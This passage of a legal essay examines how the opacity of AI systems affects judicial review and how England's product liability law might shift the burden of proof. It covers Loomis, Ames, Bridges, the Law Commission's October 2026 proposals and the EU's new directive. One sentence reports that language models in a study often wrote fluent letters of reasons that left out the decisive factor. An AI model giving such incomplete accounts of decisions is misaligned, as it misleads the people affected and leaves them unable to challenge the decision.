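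Having an official take the final decision may not solve the problem. An error in the system's output can carry over into the official's decision, and people tend to trust automated systems too much. Opacity can also make it unclear whether an authority has a duty to act. For instance, a council must house certain children in need, and courts give some weight to a social worker's judgement of whether a young person is under 18. The Commission asks how much weight an opaque system's estimate should get, but does not answer the question.

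Some authorities must also give reasons good enough for the person affected to understand the decision and judge whether to challenge it. The Commission worries that adequate reasons may be impossible where an AI system made or shaped the decision. It does not mention the further danger that a language model could easily write a fluent letter of reasons but leave out the factor that mattered, as the models Chen and colleagues tested often did. The applicant would then not know what to challenge.

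Disclosure is usually narrower in judicial review than in an injury claim. Instead, the public authority has a duty of candour. It must give the court a full and honest account of its decision, but it cannot pass on what the system's supplier never told it.

### Loomis and Ames

The Commission cites a Wisconsin case, *State v Loomis* (2016), as an example of the use of a secret sentencing tool. The judge had considered a score from COMPAS, which estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Loomis argued that this was unfair, partly because the tool was secret. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that the score rested on public data and Loomis's own answers and was not the only factor in the sentence. But it required future reports to include a warning to judges about the tool's limits.

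The first of those reasons looks weak, because Loomis could check the facts that went into the tool but not how much weight it gave them. An accurate fact could still have counted for far too much. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the developers were routinely asked how COMPAS worked, but that "[f]ew answers were available".

English judges have been less willing to accept secrecy. *R (Ames) v Lord Chancellor* (2018), which the Commission mentions in an endnote, was about barristers' fees for a complex fraud trial. The Legal Aid Agency had worked out its offer with a "calculator" that it refused to disclose. Legal Futures' *Client wins JR over fees on offer to his barristers* reports that the judges said the calculator "may be the sole determinant" of an increase in the offer. Without seeing it, they found the agency's assurances that it had considered the weight and complexity of the case to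 be of "very limited value".

The High Court found that the agency had breached a duty of transparency and clarity. According to Legal Action's *Legal aid agency loses judicial review on fees in complex cases*, it also found that keeping the calculator secret had caused serious procedural unfairness and had no rational basis, and that the agency's calculations contained errors. The Law Gazette reports that Lord Justice Holroyde could not understand why the agency had wanted to keep the calculator secret.

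The calculator used a simple formula, unlike a neural network. *Johnson v Lord Chancellor* (2025), a later dispute, sets out the assumptions behind a similar fee calculator. That calculator allows 1.25 minutes for each page of prosecution evidence and counts a quarter of the unused pages at 30 seconds each. It then adds 250 hours for other preparation and two hours for each day of the trial. For a 60-day trial with 10,000 pages of prosecution evidence and 20,000 unused pages, it would allow about 208 hours for the prosecution evidence, about 42 for the unused pages and 120 for the trial days, which makes 620 hours with the fixed 250. A barrister who thinks 1.25 minutes a page is too little can say so and work out how many hours a fairer figure would add.

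*Ames* is therefore good authority against needless secrecy, but it does not settle what a public body should do if its system has no such list of assumptions. *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020) goes a bit further. The police had used facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether it was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer would not reveal details of its training data, for commercial reasons. The Court of Appeal said this might be understandable but did not relieve the police of their own legal duty to check for bias. On that approach, a public body takes a legal risk if it uses a system it cannot examine, so it has a reason to demand access, or at least thorough tests, before it signs the contract.

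### People who do not know that AI was involved

These procedures cannot help someone who never learns that an AI system affected them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, addressed this problem in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September. The committee found that AI systems are opaque and that people are often unaware of their use, both of which make harm more likely. It also concluded that gaps in the law will leave some people without redress. In its news release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee said that AI endangers the right to an effective remedy because there is too little transparency about its use in decisions and there are too few effective ways to challenge them.

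The Joint Committee on Human Rights also found that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot risks. As a result, the organisation that a victim is most likely to sue may hold few of the records that would explain what happened.

The committee wants an AI Bill with transparency duties for everyone in the supply chain. The main duty, quoted in Rijo (2026), *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, would require organisations that use systems with significant effects on people to say when they are using AI and give "a full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for". This would help people discover that they may have a claim and whom to ask for documents. But a bank could comply by telling customers that it uses AI to assess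 loan applications, without telling a rejected customer why it turned them down.

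## Should the burden of proof move to the defendant?

In its 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission asks only whether any liability gap is unsatisfactory enough to be worth filling. It addressed the burden of proof later, in a separate project on product liability (the law on harm from defective products).

The terms of reference for the Law Commission's *Product Liability* project came out on 8 December 2025. Paragraph 4(6) includes the question of whether the burden on claimants is "too onerous", and lists three reasons why AI might make it so. AI is opaque "even to experts or AI developers". It acts autonomously and adapts, which makes it hard to say how safe people are entitled to expect it to be. And liability depends on the product's condition when the producer supplied it, so a defect that develops later may not give anyone a claim.

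The consultation paper followed on 8 October 2026. Anyone can respond until 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

### What the Consumer Protection Act already does

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault. The claimant must prove damage, a defect, and that the defect caused the damage.

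According to Legal 500, the Act covers death, personal injury and damage to private property worth more than £275, with no upper limit on damages. It does not cover purely financial loss, so neither the Act nor a presumption added to it would help someone whose bank's AI system wrongly refused them a loan.

A product is defective under section 3 if its safety is "not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". The court considers how the producer marketed the product, any warnings, and what people could reasonably be expected to do with it. Claimants do not have to explain how the defect arose. *Investigating Defective Products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987* (McAdams and Pearl, 2017) draws this point from *Baker v KTM*, where a motorcycle's front brake seized. Mondaq's *Hufford v Samsung* traces the same approach to *Ide v ATB Sales*, where the Court of Appeal thought it enough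 to show that a defect, and not something else, caused the loss.

So the Act already tolerates a good deal of opacity. A brake that seizes in normal use is less safe than a rider is entitled to expect, whatever the chemical cause. But every diagnostic tool misses some tumours, so a single miss doesn't show that a tool is defective. The patient has to show that it performs worse than people are entitled to expect, and no court has said how often a scan-reading tool may be wrong. In the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Duffourc describes the underlying mismatch between AI products, which exhibit "behavior", and the traditional test of defect, which looks for a static condition.

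Failure rates are the obvious evidence, but they can be hard to use. The Law Society of Scotland's *UK consumers losing out under product liability regime* gives *Hastings v Finsbury* (2022) as its main example of the hurdles. Hastings had a metal-on-metal hip implant and argued that it was less safe than established implants. The claim failed in the Supreme Court because the statistics did not reliably show this. Hip implants at least have national registries that record how long each model lasts, while few AI products have anything similar.

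Claimants who prove a defect may still be unable to prove that it caused their harm. Suppose people are entitled to a tool that misses 2% of tumours, and the one the hospital bought misses 3%. The tool is defective, but two out of every three patients whose tumours it missed would probably have had the same result from an acceptable tool. The chance that the defect made the difference is therefore about one in three for each patient, and all of them lose. A very similar problem arose in *XYZ v Schering Health Care* (2002), a claim under the Act about blood clots and a newer type of contraceptive pill. The judge found that the newer pills carried about 1.7 times the risk of the older ones. On that figure, only about 41% of the clots among users of the newer pills were due to the extra risk, and the claims failed.

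The Act may also not apply to software at all, a doubt the Commission mentions in endnote 67 of the 2025 paper. The Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity". Software inside a robot is part of a physical product, but if a hospital downloads its scan-reading tool or uses it over the internet, it isn't clear that anyone has supplied "goods". If no one has, the patient has no claim under the Act, however bad the tool is.

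The claimant law firm Hausfeld told the Commission that very few claims under the Act have reached trial, so there is little case law on its main terms and each new claim is riskier to bring. The Commission seems to agree that there is a problem. According to Freshfields' *Changes on the horizon*, the Commission cited reports that people have found it difficult to bring successful claims.

### The October 2026 proposal

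The Law Commission's *Product liability* project page lists the main provisional proposals. A new definition of "product" would include software and AI systems, whether built into a physical object or delivered digitally. In cases with "exceptional evidential difficulties", there would be a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism", which would reportedly let a defendant accept the presumption and pay part of the damages. The existing defences would stay, with updates for digital products.

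The project page does not specify what makes a difficulty exceptional, how large the defendant's share would be, or how the proposals treat causation. The presumption it lists covers only defect. The table shows how much these details matter when a patient sues the developer of a diagnostic tool for £100,000. It assumes that the patient still has to prove causation and that the developer's share under the risk-sharing mechanism is half.

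| What happens | The patient receives |
|---|---|
| The court finds no exceptional difficulty, and the patient cannot prove a defect | £0 |
| The presumption applies, and the developer disproves the defect | £0 |
| The presumption applies, the developer cannot disprove the defect, and the patient proves causation | £100,000 |
| The presumption applies, the developer cannot disprove the defect, but the patient cannot prove causation | £0 |
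| The developer accepts the presumption and pays the assumed half share | £50,000 |

The fourth row could be common. In the example of a tool that misses 3% of tumours instead of 2%, presuming the defect doesn't help the patient, who couldn't prove causation. How serious this is depends on how a court describes the presumed defect. If the defect is that the tool missed a tumour it should have caught, the patient only has to show that earlier treatment would have helped. But if the defect is a poor overall failure rate, the patient still has to show that this miss was one of the extra misses.

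The last row depends on the developer's choice. Suppose fighting the claim would cost the developer £20,000 in legal fees whatever the result, because a defendant who wins a personal injury case usually cannot recover its costs from the claimant. If the developer has a 70% chance of disproving the defect, fighting costs £50,000 on average, which is the fees plus a 30% chance of paying £100,000. That is the same as paying half. A developer with weaker evidence would do better to accept the presumption, and one with stronger evidence would do better to fight.

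A developer with no defence to the claim would owe £100,000 under a plain presumption but only £50,000 under the mechanism, so developers with the worst evidence would benefit most from the discount. The Commission could reduce this problem by offering the mechanism only to defendants that have kept and disclosed proper records.

Partial payment makes more sense where nobody can find out what happened. Suppose 100 patients each have a £100,000 claim, and experts agree that defective tools injured 30 of them, but nobody can tell which 30. The developers pay nothing if the patients must prove a defect, and £10 million if the developers must disprove one, although defective tools caused only £3 million of the harm. Paying 30% of every claim produces the right total, but it gives each of the 30 patients too little and the other 70 money they are not owed. Paying a fixed half of every claim would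 come to £5 million. English law normally refuses to scale damages to probability, as it did for the boy with the injured hip in *Hotson*, so the Commission is proposing a bigger change than the phrase "risk-sharing" suggests.

It is also unclear how the presumption would fit with the existing defences. Under section 4(1)(e), a producer escapes liability by showing that, given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time, producers of such products could not have been expected to discover the defect. A developer might argue that this covers a defect nobody can identify even now, but *A v National Blood Authority* (2001) suggests otherwise. In that case, about patients who caught hepatitis C from transfusions, the judge held that the defence was not available once the risk was known, even though no test at the time could find the infected bags. Developers know that neural networks sometimes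 fail for reasons nobody can find. But if the updated defence were more generous to developers, it could cancel much of the presumption's benefit to claimants.

### How the EU has dealt with the same problem

The 1987 Act implemented a 1985 EU directive, which the EU has replaced with *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product. As LexBlog notes, it does not apply in England and Wales, though British companies that sell in the EU will have to deal with it.

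The new directive entered into force in December 2024, but it covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until the same date to write it into national law. The new presumptions were therefore still untested at the start of December 2026, and the old rules will continue to govern products already on the market.

CMS report that a large proportion of respondents to the consultation before the directive called the burden of proof an obstacle. The EU responded with Articles 9 and 10. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. Taylor Wessing's *Product liability directive* points out that English and Irish litigants have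 long faced onerous disclosure, whereas many member states have very limited disclosure rules. Copying Article 9 would therefore change English law much less than copying Article 10.

Article 10 begins with the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove defect, damage and causation. It then sets out several presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence under Article 9, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
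- The court presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect.
- The court presumes defect, causation or both if the claimant faces "excessive difficulties", in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that the thing to be presumed is likely.

The presumption for undisclosed evidence deals with secrecy, and the one for excessive difficulties deals with complexity. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, give machine learning as an example of complex technology. According to the recitals, a claimant need not explain an AI system's characteristics to show that the difficulties are excessive.

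The directive has no equivalent of the Commission's risk-sharing, so a patient with a £100,000 claim who met the conditions would get the whole sum unless the developer rebutted the presumption. Another difference is that the EU expressly allows courts to presume causation.

The word "likely" could cause trouble if English law borrowed it. Many continental courts require something close to certainty before they treat a fact as proved, so a claimant there who only has to show that a defect is likely gains a great deal. In England the ordinary standard is already "more likely than not". If "likely" meant the same thing, the presumption would help only those claimants who could have won without it. English judges sometimes give the word a weaker meaning. In *Three Rivers v Bank of England* (2002), the Court of Appeal read it as "may well" in the rule on disclosure from third parties. A British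 statute would need to define which meaning applies.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. If a claimant proved that the defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI system's output, the court would in certain cases have presumed a causal link between the breach and the output. The patient in the skipped-test example needs almost exactly this presumption, although it is doubtful whether a 30% chance counts as "reasonably likely". The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. The EU has therefore made it easier to prove claims for defective products but left the rules on proving negligence to each member state.

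### Should the developer lose when nobody knows?

The usual argument for moving the burden is that the defendant holds the evidence. Chambers' *Defective by design* says of claims under the old EU rules that manufacturers typically know far more about their products than the people injured by them. This argument is convincing when the problem is secrecy, because a company that can produce its test records but chooses not to has little reason to object if the court presumes against it.

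Moving the burden of proof to the developer is much harder to justify when a system is opaque because of its complexity, since the developer may have no explanation to give. In that case, moving the burden produces no new evidence and only changes who loses. A supporter has to argue that the developer *ought* to lose. The Joint Committee on Human Rights gives a reason when it says that responsibility to prevent harm should sit with those best able to do so. The developer chose to sell a system it could not explain, and it can spread the cost of accidents across all its customers. It can also run experiments, such as retraining the system with better data, at a fraction of what they would cost an injured patient. If those experiments show that the tool was as safe as it should have been, they would rebut the presumption against the developer without anyone having to interpret the network.

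Moving the burden would also give developers a strong incentive to keep logs, because they would lose if the logs were missing. Under the present rule, missing logs may well help them. But the incentive works only if developers can win by producing good records. If courts insisted on a full explanation of the output before they accepted that a tool was sound, careful developers would lose along with careless ones and would gain nothing by keeping better records. Courts could also demand too little. In an earlier consultation, APIL, the claimant lawyers' association, objected to courts treating regulatory approval as strong evidence that a product was not defective. If approval alone were enough to rebut the presumption, few patients would benefit from the presumption.

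The main objection is that some defendants would pay for products that had nothing wrong with them. Parliament chose to make producers liable for defects, not for every accident involving their products, and a presumption that developers can hardly ever rebut comes close to removing that limit. The strength of this objection depends on how often the presumption applies. The Commission's word "exceptional" suggests that it would apply rarely. But opacity is normal for neural networks, so a court might find exceptional difficulty in nearly every AI claim if it compares them with claims about kettles and ladders, and in none if it compares them with each other.

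Business fears are partly about moving the burden of proof. Freshfields, which acts largely for companies, says in *New terms of reference for UK product liability reform project* that it told the Commission that "overly dramatic, pro-claimant reforms" would burden businesses and make the UK less attractive for investment and innovation. The terms of reference also treat promoting innovation as a consideration. The worry is reasonable, but the EU's new rules weaken it, because a developer that sells in both the UK and the EU will face presumptions in the larger EU market anyway. The worry is stronger for small British firms that sell only at home.

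Judges cannot use the common law to rewrite the Act's definition of a product or to give a claimant half the damages. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's confidence in the existing common law, which A&O Shearman describe, therefore does not show that reform is unnecessary.

The European consumer organisation BEUC (2020) argued that the old directive left many consumers unprotected against products that take autonomous decisions, and wanted the rules to cover digital services and content as well as physical goods. *Empowering people to hold tech accountable*, by the think tank IPPR, puts more of the blame on British civil procedure, which it argues thwarts legal action against technology companies. It also argues that the opacity and scale of technology make the harm a new kind of policy problem. If procedure is the obstacle, a presumption is of limited use to someone who cannot afford to start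 a claim. APIL has asked for "opt-out" group actions, which cover everyone affected unless they choose to leave, and these might do more than a presumption for large numbers of people with small claims.

The Commission says that insurers are among the groups that have called for reform, but it does not say what they asked for. It wants a regime that lets insurers price the risks of new technology properly. A presumption would probably raise developers' premiums, since more claims would succeed. But a fixed share might be easier to price than the present uncertainty, because insurers could estimate the total cost from the expected number of accidents. Until courts had decided what "exceptional" means, insurers would have little basis for their estimates. Osborne Clarke have already told software developers that reform could affect their insurance.

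Few opinions are on the public record. The Law Commission's *Initial Scoping Questionnaire* (2025) promised that the Commission would not publicly quote or attribute answers, to encourage frank ones. Most of the positions described here also predate the October proposal, so they are not judgments on risk-sharing.

The government may extend the argument beyond injuries. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government promised in its October 2026 budget to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, building on the Commission's review. It has not said whether it wants companies to be liable to victims in court or only to meet new legal duties. If it chooses liability in court, a business whose systems fail after an attack could face the same difficulty as the patient.
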